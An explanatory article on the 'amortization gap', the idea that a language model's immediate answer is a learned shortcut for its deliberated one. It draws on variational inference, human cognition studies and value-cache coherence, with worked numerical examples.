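# The amortization gap between a language model's immediate and deliberated answers

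## Two ways a language model can answer a question about what it prefers

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. To find out what a model prefers, researchers often ask it to choose between two options. The model can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. The two answers usually agree. One proposed explanation for the cases where they differ, called the *amortization gap*, is that the immediate answer is a learned shortcut and the difference is the shortcut's error.

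An invented example shows how the two answers can disagree. A dying man gives a nurse a sealed letter for his son, and she promises to deliver it. After his death, she learns that the letter will hurt the son badly and tell him nothing useful. Option A is to deliver the letter, and option B is to destroy it. A researcher presents the dilemma to a model, demands only "A" or "B" in reply, and gets A. The researcher then presents it to the same model in a new conversation and invites it to reason first. This time the model writes three paragraphs about whether a promise binds someone who didn't know what she was promising, and what the father would have wanted had he foreseen the harm, before answering B.

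This case is an illustration, and a particular model may not behave this way. The two requests closely follow real ones, though. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave models pairs of statements and asked which state of the world they would prefer. One version of the prompt demanded only "A" or "B". The other told the model to take its time and reason before giving a final letter. The *immediate answer* is the reply to the first kind of request, and the *deliberated answer* is the reply to the second.

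### One pass or many

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In one *forward pass* the network takes all the text so far, puts it through a fixed stack of layers, and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

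where $T$, the *temperature*, is a number that the user can often set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs another pass on the longer text, and so on until the reply is complete. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token more heavily, and at temperature zero the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

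Because answers are sampled, two of them can differ by chance. If a pass gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, two runs of the same request will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. So the nurse's A and B, one from each mode, would not be enough to show that the modes differ. In practice the noise is often much smaller. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times each with reasoning and three times without. Depending on the model and the mode, the three verdicts were not all the same for between zero and seven of the 100 scenarios.

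When the model must answer with a single letter, its first forward pass after the question determines the answer. A *chain of thought*, which is text the model writes before its answer, changes this in two ways.

One difference is how much computation can run in sequence. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, which limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it outputs an answer. Writing out reasoning first raises this limit, because each sampled token is fed back in as input, and the next pass can use the previous pass's result, compressed into a word. Since every token of reasoning takes a pass, token counts give a rough measure of the difference. In Madur's experiment, the average chain ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, a spread that makes comparisons between providers hard to interpret.

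The other is the text that the final pass takes in. When the model produces its B, the input contains the dilemma and three paragraphs about promises and the wishes of the dead. The final pass has access to those paragraphs in much the same way as to the researcher's words. If the chain contains the claim that an uninformed promise does not bind, that claim affects the probabilities of A and B whether or not it is true.

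Both differences fit into a pair of formulas. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, $x$ for the dilemma with a demand for one letter, and $x'$ for the dilemma with an invitation to reason. The probability that the immediate answer is A is

$$p_\theta(A \mid x)$$

and the probability that the deliberated answer is A is

$$\sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x')\; p_\theta(A \mid x', c)$$

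where $c$ ranges over all the chains of thought the model might write. The sum is there because the software samples the chain as well. One run may dwell on the promise and another on the son, and the two may end in different letters. The same $\theta$ stands in both formulas: no second network takes over when the model reasons, and nothing in the weights changes along the way.

Reasoning counts as a chain of thought only if it comes before the answer. A model that answers and then explains itself has still given an immediate answer, because the explanation came too late to affect the choice. Madur's prompt, for example, asks for a verdict first and for two or three sentences of reasoning later in the same form, so with the reasoning mode off, the verdict is an immediate answer.

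### The switch between instant and thinking modes

A user can get a deliberated answer from almost any model by asking for one in the prompt. Most providers now also train their models to reason before replying and offer a setting that controls it. Common names for its two ends are *instant* and *thinking* mode. For each of the five models, Madur kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) fixed and changed only this setting. Ajayi and colleagues changed the setting and the wording of the prompt together, so their comparison measures the combined effect.

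The simplest setting is an on/off switch, which Together AI, a company that hosts openly released models, offers for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with reasoning on by default. OpenAI's "reasoning effort" parameter instead ranges from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though a given model may not support every value. OpenAI hides the chain of reasoning from developers using its API, but the chain still takes up room in the model's input and OpenAI bills for it. OpenAI suggests "none" for jobs where speed matters most, such as voice applications and classification. Classification can require a good deal of judgement, for instance when a model sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable, so immediate answers to value-laden questions are probably common in commercial use.

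Other settings let the model decide whether to reason first. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses each request and reasons only when doing so seems likely to improve the reply, so one conversation can include replies with and without a chain of thought. The user can make reasoning more or less likely by setting an effort level. At the default level, "high", Claude almost always reasons first, and at "low" it skips the reasoning on simple tasks. The user can also suppress the chain of thought by writing "Answer directly without deliberating" in the message. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default, in which the amount of reasoning depends on how complex the request is. The model presumably decides whether to reason in ordinary forward passes with no chain of thought before them, so the decision would itself be an immediate answer.

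Changing the effort level also changes the text the network receives, even before the first token of reasoning, because the system writes the chosen effort value into the prompt, according to Anthropic's guide.

ChatGPT offers users this choice in a menu. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol serves all four levels: Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. People on the free plan get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for both everyday replies and the "Think" option. Instant offers a fast response, but not necessarily one without reasoning. With the earlier GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could move a request from Instant to Thinking by itself if the task looked complex.

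Researchers can no longer simply turn off reasoning in some of the newest models to get an immediate answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the effort to "none", and Anthropic describes adaptive thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 as "always on", although the model still decides when to reason. Researchers can still turn reasoning off in older and smaller models. For Claude Sonnet 5, for example, AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives a "disabled" value that does this.

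Both kinds of answer occur in ordinary use. The same person may get an immediate answer and a deliberated one from a model on the same day, without having chosen either.

### What "preference" means here

In this literature, a model's *preference* is a tendency to choose one option over another that holds across repeated samples, option orders and wordings of the question. The last two conditions are needed because models are often sensitive to details unrelated to the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a strict criterion under which a model is responding to surface form, and has expressed no preference, if its choice changes with the labels (a/b to x/y) or the order of the options. The paper ran both checks on 30 models choosing between a sooner and a later reward.

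Ajayi and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times, ten with the options in one order and ten with them reversed, and combined the results into one win rate. A model that always picks the first option would choose each option ten times, which looks like indifference even though the model is not responding to the options themselves. Researchers can distinguish the two only by checking the results for each order separately. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls such models "position-locked" and left DeepSeek out of one of its comparisons for this reason.

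Researchers usually control for the effect of wording by asking the same question several times in different words. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used four versions of the instructions for each set of items. For a set of jokes, for instance, two versions cast the model as a professional comedian and two did not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used five templates and took the highest-scoring token each time to avoid sampling noise. In one setting, it also let the model answer that it had an equal preference or that it depends. These options are useful because a model told to choose A or B will pick one even if it has no preference.

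No study can try every wording, and the choice of wordings affects the result. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put its 18 dilemmas to eight models again in English translation, and between two and six of each model's answers flipped. The share of responses choosing each option changed by about 0.20 on average. These are large changes, given that few people would say the translation asks a different question. "Stable" in the definition therefore has to mean stable over a stated range of conditions, and a preference that is stable over one range may not be stable over a wider one.

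Ajayi and colleagues think that even stability is too weak a test of preference. If a model really prefers A to B, they argue, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, barring unusual cases. They present their test in the context of an ongoing disagreement among researchers. Some hold that a language model has no values of its own and plays whichever character fits the conversation, while others hold that stable values emerge as models get larger.

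The working definition is neutral in that dispute. Something can have a stable tendency toward an outcome without wanting it, as a weighted coin does when it tends to fall heads. Counting how often a language model answers A or B therefore can't settle on its own whether the model wants anything, or whether it would mind getting the option it didn't choose.

### The shortcut proposal

Suppose we run all these checks on the nurse's dilemma. Over many samples, with the options in both orders and the question in several wordings, the model picks A when it must answer at once and B when it can reason first. The model then has a stable tendency in each mode, but the two tendencies differ.

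Working through a dilemma takes a language model hundreds or thousands of passes. According to the shortcut proposal, training has taught the network to produce in one pass roughly what the long way would have produced, much as someone who has often worked out the same sum ends up remembering the total. Machine learning researchers call this kind of training *amortized inference*, because a large amount of computation done in advance serves all later cases. A shortcut learned from many cases will suit the typical one. Keeping a promise to a dying man is usually right, so the model answers A at once, and the details that count against A influence it only when it works through them.

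A language model's immediate answer is a shortcut for deliberation only if training pushed that answer towards the result deliberation would have reached. Alternatively, the network may have learned one habit from multiple-choice tests and another from essays on ethics, with neither approximating the other. The two answers would still sometimes differ, but the difference would not be an error in either of them.

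The proposal also bears on which answer shows the model's values. If A is a rough guess at B, it makes sense to treat A as a slip and B as what the model favours, provided that the reasoning revealed a preference the model already had. A person who reasons her way out of a promise may have discovered what she cares about or talked herself into something, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

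## Amortized inference and the error it adds

The shortcut proposal takes its central idea from statistics and machine learning, where the slow computation has an exact target, so researchers can measure how far a shortcut's answer is from that target and how much of the distance comes from using the shortcut.

### The inference problem

A doctor sees a patient's symptoms and wants to know what illness lies behind them. The symptoms are the *observation*, $x$, and the illness is the *hidden cause*, $z$. Suppose the doctor knows how common each illness is, $p(z)$, and how often each one produces these symptoms, $p(x \mid z)$. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each illness given the symptoms:

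$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

The denominator can be hard to compute because it has a term for every possible hidden cause. One illness that is either present or absent gives two terms, but 30 illnesses that can occur in any combination give more than a billion. When $z$ is a list of continuous numbers that a neural network turns into an observation, the sum becomes an integral that generally cannot be calculated exactly, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018).

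*Variational inference* replaces the calculation with a search. A researcher picks a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member $q$ that comes closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

which averages the log of the ratio between the two distributions, weighting each $z$ by its probability under $q$, and equals zero only when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

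It may look impossible to minimize the distance to a posterior that nobody can calculate. The way round this is an identity:

$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}[q] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises $\mathcal{L}[q]$ must lower the KL divergence by the same amount. The *evidence lower bound*, $\mathcal{L}[q]$, requires only $p(x,z)$, the numerator in Bayes' rule, which is usually easy to compute. A learner can therefore move $q$ towards the correct posterior without being given it.

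### Searching every time or learning once

*Direct optimization* runs this search from scratch for each observation. The doctor's computer starts from a rough $q$ for this patient and adjusts it in small steps until $\mathcal{L}[q]$ stops rising. It reuses none of this work for the next patient.

In amortized inference, an engineer instead trains one *inference network*, with weights $\phi$, to take in any $x$ and output a distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ in a single pass. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the evidence lower bound as high as possible on average:

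$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}[q_\phi(z \mid x)]\big]$$

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described this approach as doing computation upfront to answer a wide range of queries quickly. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many years.

That formula averages over observations in proportion to how often they occur. The network uses the same weights for every observation, so if its capacity is limited, it may have to give up accuracy on some observations to gain it on others. Direct optimization avoids this tradeoff by choosing a separate $q$ for each $x$.

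### Splitting the error in two

A network's output can miss the posterior for two reasons, and Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated them. Let $q^*$ be the member of the allowed family that comes closest to the posterior for a particular $x$. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

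where $q$, $q^*$ and $p$ are all distributions over $z$ given the same $x$.

The *inference gap* is the distance from the network's output to the true posterior. The *approximation gap* is the part that would remain even after a perfect search, because the family has no better member. If the posterior has two peaks and the family contains only single bell curves, more searching can't close this gap. The *amortization gap* is the rest of the inference gap. It can't be negative, since $q^*$ is by definition at least as close to the posterior as any other member of the family. Direct optimization could in principle remove it.

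The amortization gap compares the network's answer with $q^*$, the best answer of the same kind, so a search that reaches $q^*$ may still end up far from the true posterior.

### A worked example

Suppose $z$ is whether a patient has flu. Patients with a cough and a fever ($x_1$) have flu with probability 0.9, and patients with only a cough ($x_2$) have it with probability 0.6. A very coarse inference network detects the cough but not the fever, so it has to output the same probability for both groups.

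The allowed family here contains every probability from 0 to 1, so its best member is the posterior itself. The approximation gap is therefore zero, and all of the error is the amortization gap.

Minimizing the average KL divergence means averaging the log odds of the two posteriors. The log odds of 0.9 are $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$, and those of 0.6 are $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the average is 1.301, which converts back to a probability of about 0.786. The gaps are then

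$$0.786 \ln\frac{0.786}{0.9} + 0.214 \ln\frac{0.214}{0.1} \approx 0.056 \quad \text{for } x_1$$

$$0.786 \ln\frac{0.786}{0.6} + 0.214 \ln\frac{0.214}{0.4} \approx 0.078 \quad \text{for } x_2$$

If patients with a fever are nine times as common as those without, the weighted average of the log odds is $0.9 \times 2.197 + 0.1 \times 0.405 \approx 2.018$, and the best shared output rises to about 0.883.

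| Share of patients with a fever | Network's output | Gap for $x_1$ (nats) | Gap for $x_2$ (nats) | Average gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| 90% | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.197 | 0.021 |

The average gap has fallen by more than two thirds, but the gap for the rare patients is two and a half times what it was. Someone who checked the network on a random sample of patients would see the average improvement but could miss the larger error on the rare ones.

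These gaps do not change the diagnosis if a doctor must name the likelier option, because the network's 0.883 and the correct 0.6 both favor flu. But if the correct probability for a cough without fever were 0.4 and the nine-to-one mix stayed the same, the network would output about 0.874 for everyone, and the doctor would name the less likely option for every patient in the rare group.

### The gap on images

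Cremer and colleagues coined their terms to study *variational autoencoders*, pairs of networks that learn to generate data such as images. One network, the *decoder*, turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. The other, the *encoder*, is an inference network that takes an image and outputs a distribution over the numbers that might have produced it. In the main experiments, $z$ had 50 numbers, and the simpler of two families of distributions gave each number its own independent bell curve.

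To find $q^*$, the researchers ran a separate search for every image. Each search began from the same generic starting point and stopped after ten successive checks, 100 steps apart, showed no improvement. This took so much computation that they measured the gaps on only 1,000 images each from the two easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 100 from the hardest, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, with each colour value reduced to on or off).

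| Dataset | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Inference gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

On the digits, the two sources of error were about equal. On the photographs, amortization accounted for 72% of the total error, and for 96% when Cremer and colleagues trained the model with a more flexible family. The figures for amortization may be slightly low, because any search that stopped short of the true $q^*$ would understate the encoder's error.

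Most of the gap seems to reflect the limits of the encoder. A larger encoder cut it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. With a trained MNIST decoder frozen so that the posteriors could not change, a new encoder with no hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats, compared with an approximation gap of 1.91. Encoders also did worse on images outside the training set, while the approximation gap stayed about the same.

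The approximation gap was small partly because the decoder had adapted to the encoder. The two networks train together, so the decoder can learn to generate images in a way that makes the posteriors resemble independent bell curves. On MNIST, the gap between the best such curves and the posterior was 1.43 nats in the model trained with them and 24.60 nats in the model trained with the flexible family. Training in these models changes both the encoder and the posterior it approximates, so the target of inference is not always independent of the shortcut used to reach it.

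### Refining the first guess

One compromise between a network's quick guess and an accurate search is to start the search from the guess. The network supplies a rough $q$, and ordinary optimization then adjusts it for the case at hand. Cremer and colleagues report that Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman did this in 2017 and found that it improved training on sparse, high-dimensional data.

More recent work trains the network to do the adjusting as well. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) built networks that repeatedly take their current solution and a new batch of data and output a better solution. They trained each step to make the largest immediate improvement. They also amortized over whole tasks rather than single observations. In their image tests, each task scrambled the pixels and reassigned the labels at random, and the network had to work out the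 new labelling from examples.

In the version that refines its prediction directly, the error rate on MNIST tasks was 24.9% after one step, 12.4% after five and 9.7% after ten. On tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it fell from 43.0% to 13.3% and then 12.3%. Most of the improvement came within the first five steps. Extra steps did not help a version that first compressed the examples into a summary. Its error rate on MNIST tasks was 72.5% after one step and 75.1% after ten.

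It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the extra computation, because each step also used a new batch of examples, so a ten-step network had seen more data than a one-step network. Mittal and colleagues also report error on the task and do not compare each answer with the best available one, so their results show that refinement can help but do not measure how much of an amortization gap it closes.

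A search that stops too early can give a worse answer than the guess it is meant to correct. In their timing test, a standard optimizer reached a loss of 112 (lower is better) after 100 steps and about 0.4 seconds, while a single pass through a trained network reached about 16 in 0.05 seconds. The optimizer would presumably have matched this with enough time.

### Reused answers in human reasoning

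People also infer hidden causes quickly, and cognitive scientists have proposed that they do it by reusing earlier inferences. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, noted that in most models of human reasoning, the mind works out each question from scratch. They tested whether people reuse inferences by asking 146 participants, in two groups of 73, questions about a small army whose officers the enemy was trying to bribe.

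The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Each of the other officers defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. Participants learned what some officers had done, guessed whether another had defected, and rated their confidence. The researchers converted this rating into a probability.

In a simpler question, participants estimated the probability that a middle-ranking officer had defected, given whether each of his two subordinates had. If both had, the correct answer would be $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 0.84. In a harder question, they estimated the probability that the general had defected, given the same kind of information and whether one more officer had. Working out the middle-ranking officer's probability is a natural step towards working out the general's, so anyone who had already done it could reuse the result. One group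 answered the simpler question first, and the other group answered the harder one first.

If people reuse an earlier answer, they should reuse its mistakes too. Gershman and Goodman took each participant's own answer to the simpler question, right or wrong, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what that person should conclude about the general. These predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.28 in the group that saw the simpler question first. In the other group the correlation was −0.11, which was not statistically different from zero. Neither group showed a correlation on a matched question that offered nothing to reuse. In a second experiment, people also answered faster when they had an earlier answer to build on.

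The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Gershman and Goodman left open how people reach an answer in the first place.

Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, measured how strongly a mistake on one question carries over to a related one. In one experiment, 80 people judged how likely it was that a scene containing, for example, a table also contained something beginning with C. Mentioning typical examples, such as a chair or a curtain, raised their estimates by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and mentioning atypical ones, such as a cannon or a cow, lowered them by about 15. When the same people then answered a related question with no examples, such as one about things beginning with C or R, a bias of about 5 points remained in each direction. Answers to the two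 questions correlated at 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and at only 0.15 when they did not, which suggests that people were not simply repeating a high or low number.

### Base rates and the learned shortcut

Reusing one stored answer is the simplest kind of amortization. An inference network goes further by learning a function that also applies to new questions. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed that the human brain has something similar, a *recognition model*, whose limits explain a long-standing puzzle about human error.

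People make opposite mistakes in different experiments. In one example, there are 100 bags of poker chips. Ten are "red" bags, in which 90% of the chips are red, and ninety are "blue" bags, in which 10% are. Someone picks a bag at random and draws one red chip from it. A red bag is nine times as likely as a blue bag to produce a red chip, but there are nine times as many blue bags, so the probability that this is a red bag is 0.5. A person who answers 0.9 has ignored how rare red bags are, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*, while one who answers 0.1 has ignored the chip. Early experiments with bags of this kind, by Ward Edwards and his students, found that people reacted too little to the chips, but other studies found that they reacted too little to base rates.

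The recognition-model account attributes both errors to a shortcut adapted to the questions the system usually gets. If the two kinds of bag have nearly always been equally common, the right answer has depended almost entirely on the chips, so a system with limited capacity does well to ignore the base rate. Asked about the ten red bags, it outputs close to 0.9. If the chips have seldom helped distinguish the bags, the same system learns to rely on the base rate and outputs close to 0.1. Like the flu network, the system becomes more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones.

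The theory has an advantage over the view that people choose among rules of thumb according to which has worked best. Learning which rule works requires feedback, and many questions never get any, such as Dasgupta's example of how likely it is that a newly invented machine could turn a rose into a blackbird. A recognition model can train without feedback because raising the evidence lower bound requires a model of how causes produce observations, but not the correct posterior.

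One objection is that a much simpler process might produce some of the same errors. *The Bayesian Sampler* derives a related bias, the tendency to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, from a general-purpose method with no learned shortcut. On this account, people call a few instances to mind and estimate cautiously from that small sample. If someone imagines ten cases and the event occurs in all ten, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would put its probability at 11/12, or about 0.92, rather than 1.

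The objection is only a partial explanation. Avoiding extreme probabilities is not the same as under-reacting to evidence, although both literatures use the word "conservatism". Dasgupta points out that the two make the same predictions only when the hypotheses start out equally likely. Avoiding extremes also doesn't explain base-rate neglect. In the example with ten red bags, the correct answer is 0.5, and caution about extremes would not push anyone from there to 0.9.

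The two accounts also differ on what should happen when the usual mix of questions changes. A learned shortcut should adapt and produce different errors, while a fixed sampling process gives no obvious reason for the errors to change. Dasgupta and colleagues report that by altering the mix in an experiment, they could systematically control which of the two under-reactions people showed. This is good evidence that learning plays a part, at least over the course of an experiment, but weaker evidence about the beliefs people hold outside the laboratory. Two years later, *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) stated that a unified theory of base-rate neglect able to explain such beliefs still lacked empirical support.

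## How cached values make one set of preferences look inconsistent

The learned shortcuts described so far produce beliefs, such as how likely a patient is to have flu. An agent can also store estimates of how good its options are and look them up instead of working out what each option would lead to. A set of such estimates is a *value cache*. If some estimates are wrong, the agent may choose one option from memory and another after thinking, even though what it ultimately wants hasn't changed.

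In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) worked out what it means for stored values to be consistent with each other, starting with a program that has no preferences.

### A wrong number and its neighbours

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A simple program computes a number by calling itself to compute the two earlier ones. Each of those calls makes two more, so the total grows exponentially. Computing number 30, counting from zero, takes about 2.7 million calls, and nearly all of them repeat earlier work. The standard remedy, *memoization*, is to save each result the first time it is computed, which leaves only 31 results to compute.

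Suppose something overwrites one of the saved results, so that three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11. Since 3 + 5 is 8, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without looking at the rest of the cache. Wentworth calls a cache *coherent* when every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should.

A cache can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The list 2, 2, 4, 6, 10 follows the addition rule throughout, but it is not the Fibonacci sequence because its two starting numbers, which the rule does not determine, are wrong. Errors can also become harder to notice as they spread. If the program calculates new entries from the faulty 11, it will store 16 and then 27. Each is the sum of the two entries before it, so only one check fails even though every later entry is wrong.

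### Values in a number game

Wentworth's next example is a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. There are four possible moves:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Each number has a point value, and only the final number's value counts.

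The player can make more than a million sequences of ten moves from any starting number. *Dynamic programming* avoids trying them all by working backwards. After the last turn, the value of a number is its points. With one turn left, its value is the highest value the player can reach in one move, and so on back to the start. The full table has only 1,100 entries, one for each of 100 numbers at 11 points in time. To play perfectly, the player looks up every number within one move and goes to the one with the highest value.

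Write $V(n,t)$ for the stored value of number $n$ after $t$ turns, $U(n)$ for its points at the end, and $a(n)$ for the result of making move $a$. Then

$$V(n,10) = U(n), \qquad V(n,t) = \max_a V(a(n),\, t+1) \;\text{ for } t < 10$$

The second equation is the *Bellman condition*. The four moves take 23 to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the condition for 23 after five turns involves five entries:

$$V(23,5) = \max\{V(23,6),\, V(25,6),\, V(22,6),\, V(70,6)\}$$

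The points are the player's *terminal utility*, what an agent ultimately ranks outcomes by. They appear only in the entries for the end of the game. Suppose one player gains a point for each unit of the final number and another loses one. With one turn left, 23 is worth 70 to the first player and −22 to the second. The players want opposite things, but both tables satisfy the Bellman condition because it depends only on which numbers a player can reach from each number. So someone who found a table could check whether it was coherent without knowing the points.

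Wentworth concludes that if the check fails, the system doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is right about the values, since no assignment of points would produce such a table, but slightly too strong as a claim about behaviour. If someone adds 10 to every entry for turn 6, the check fails between turns 5 and 6, but the player still makes perfect moves because the ranking of the entries at turn 6 hasn't changed. Errors in a table lead to worse choices only where they change which option ranks highest.

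### Stale, corrupted and coarse entries

Outside a small game, no agent can fill in the whole table of values. Wentworth suggests that people learn the values of things over their lives, roughly as a reinforcement learning program trains a network to estimate future reward. Values learned this way can be wrong for different reasons.

A *stale* entry was correct when the agent stored it but no longer is. Suppose a woman who ultimately wants only to rest is deciding how to spend a free hour. She stored the café at 8 and a walk in the park at 5, but building work has since started next door to the café, and an hour there is now worth 3. If she chooses from memory, she goes to the café, 8 against 5. If she stops to imagine the hour, she goes for the walk, 5 against 3. An observer would see her prefer the café to the walk and the walk to the café, although her terminal utility is the same in both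 cases and only the café has changed since she stored the values.

A coherence check will not always catch a stale entry. If the woman has heard about the building work and knows that a noisy hour is worth 3 to her, her cached value of 8 for the café conflicts with the value of the hour she would spend there. If she hasn't heard about it, her entries still agree with one another, but they describe the café as it was before the work began, and thinking harder won't help her until she learns about the noise.

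A *corrupted* entry was never correct. Suppose a friend who has never visited a certain tea room praises it so often that the woman stores it at 9, although an hour there has only ever been worth 4. She will now choose it over the walk. Wentworth's example is an idea that spreads because it includes the message that spreading it is very important. Someone who absorbs that message may come to value spreading the idea, whether or not this serves anything she ultimately cares about. People take on values from one another all the time, so an entry can be corrupted without any failure of memory.

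A *coarse* entry gives one value to cases that differ. Suppose the building work has finished, and the café is worth 9 on weekdays and 2 on the crowded weekends. If the woman keeps a single average for "the café", it will be 7, so she will go there every day and collect 49 points a week. If she walked at weekends instead, she would collect 55. Updating the number can't fix this, because it would have to be above 5 on weekdays and below 5 at weekends. She needs either to keep two entries or to think about what day it is before she chooses. Of the three faults, this one most resembles the amortization gap, where one function of limited capacity has to serve many different cases.

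### Why one table cannot produce a cycle

The classic form of inconsistent preference is a cycle, in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Bad values alone cannot cause one. If an agent reads all its choices off one table at one moment, with one number per option, then choosing A over B means that A has the higher number. A cycle would require

$$v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A)$$

and no number is greater than itself. This holds however wrong the numbers are. An agent that chooses with some randomness might produce a cycle in three single choices. It would not produce one in its majority choices over many repetitions, as long as it was always more likely to pick the option with the higher value.

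Wentworth applies the same reasoning to a system whose inner workings are unknown. If the system has a cookie at time 1, it always acts to have a carrot at time 2 rather than keep the cookie. If it has a carrot, it goes for a pizza, and if it has a pizza, it goes for a cookie. No value function can match these choices, because it would have to rank a carrot at time 2 above a cookie, a pizza above a carrot, and a cookie above a pizza.

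Indifference could explain the cycle, since a system that valued all three options equally might choose any of them. One of Wentworth's two definitions rules this out by requiring the system to choose at random between options of equal value. Under the looser definition, the cycle is possible only if the three values are equal. With enough cycles among enough options, every value would have to be equal, and the system would have nothing to maximize.

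One fixed table of numbers therefore can't produce a lasting cycle, but stored verdicts about pairs of options can. Suppose the woman also considers the cinema, which is always worth 4 to her. While the café is worth 8, she compares it with the walk and remembers that the café is better. After the building work starts and the café falls to 3, she compares it with the cinema and remembers that the cinema is better. She then compares the cinema with the walk and remembers that the walk is better. Each verdict was correct when she stored it, and her terminal utility never changed, but together the verdicts put the café above the walk, the walk above the cinema and the cinema above the café.

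Values that vary with time or context can have the same effect. If the woman used a table of numbers and updated it midweek, the table would contain no cycle on either Monday or Friday. But an observer who recorded her choosing the café over the walk on Monday, and her other two choices on Friday, would find the same cycle.

*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014) describes a model in which a person's choice depends on the context. Suppose a dieter, thinking in advance about whether to eat a biscuit, gives eating it a planned value of 6 and abstaining a 7, because she would like to lose weight. When she sees the biscuit tin, values stored from past experience also affect her choice. The stored value is 6 for eating and 0 for abstaining, because she has never experienced the benefits of weight loss. If planned and stored values have equal weight, eating scores 0.5 ×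 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 and abstaining scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5, so she takes the biscuit.

In the model, planning and memory serve the same goals, discount the future at the same rate, and differ only in the information they use. This kind of lapse therefore doesn't require a struggle between a patient part of the mind and an impatient one, which is how people often explain it.

### Habits and plans in animals

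Some of the best evidence for stored values comes from animals. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain chooses actions in two ways. In *habitual* choice, it uses a stored number for each action, which summarizes how much reward the action should eventually bring but not what the reward is. In *planned* choice, which psychologists call goal-directed, it works through the likely consequences of each action step by step.

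*Outcome-devaluation* experiments can distinguish the two. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. Next, they make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat fill up on them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they withhold the food and count how often the rat presses the lever. If pressing still delivered pellets, the rat could taste an unwanted one and update the stored value of pressing.

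After devaluation, moderately trained rats press less, as they should if they are planning, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, as they should if they are relying on a stored value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) credits this discovery to Adams.

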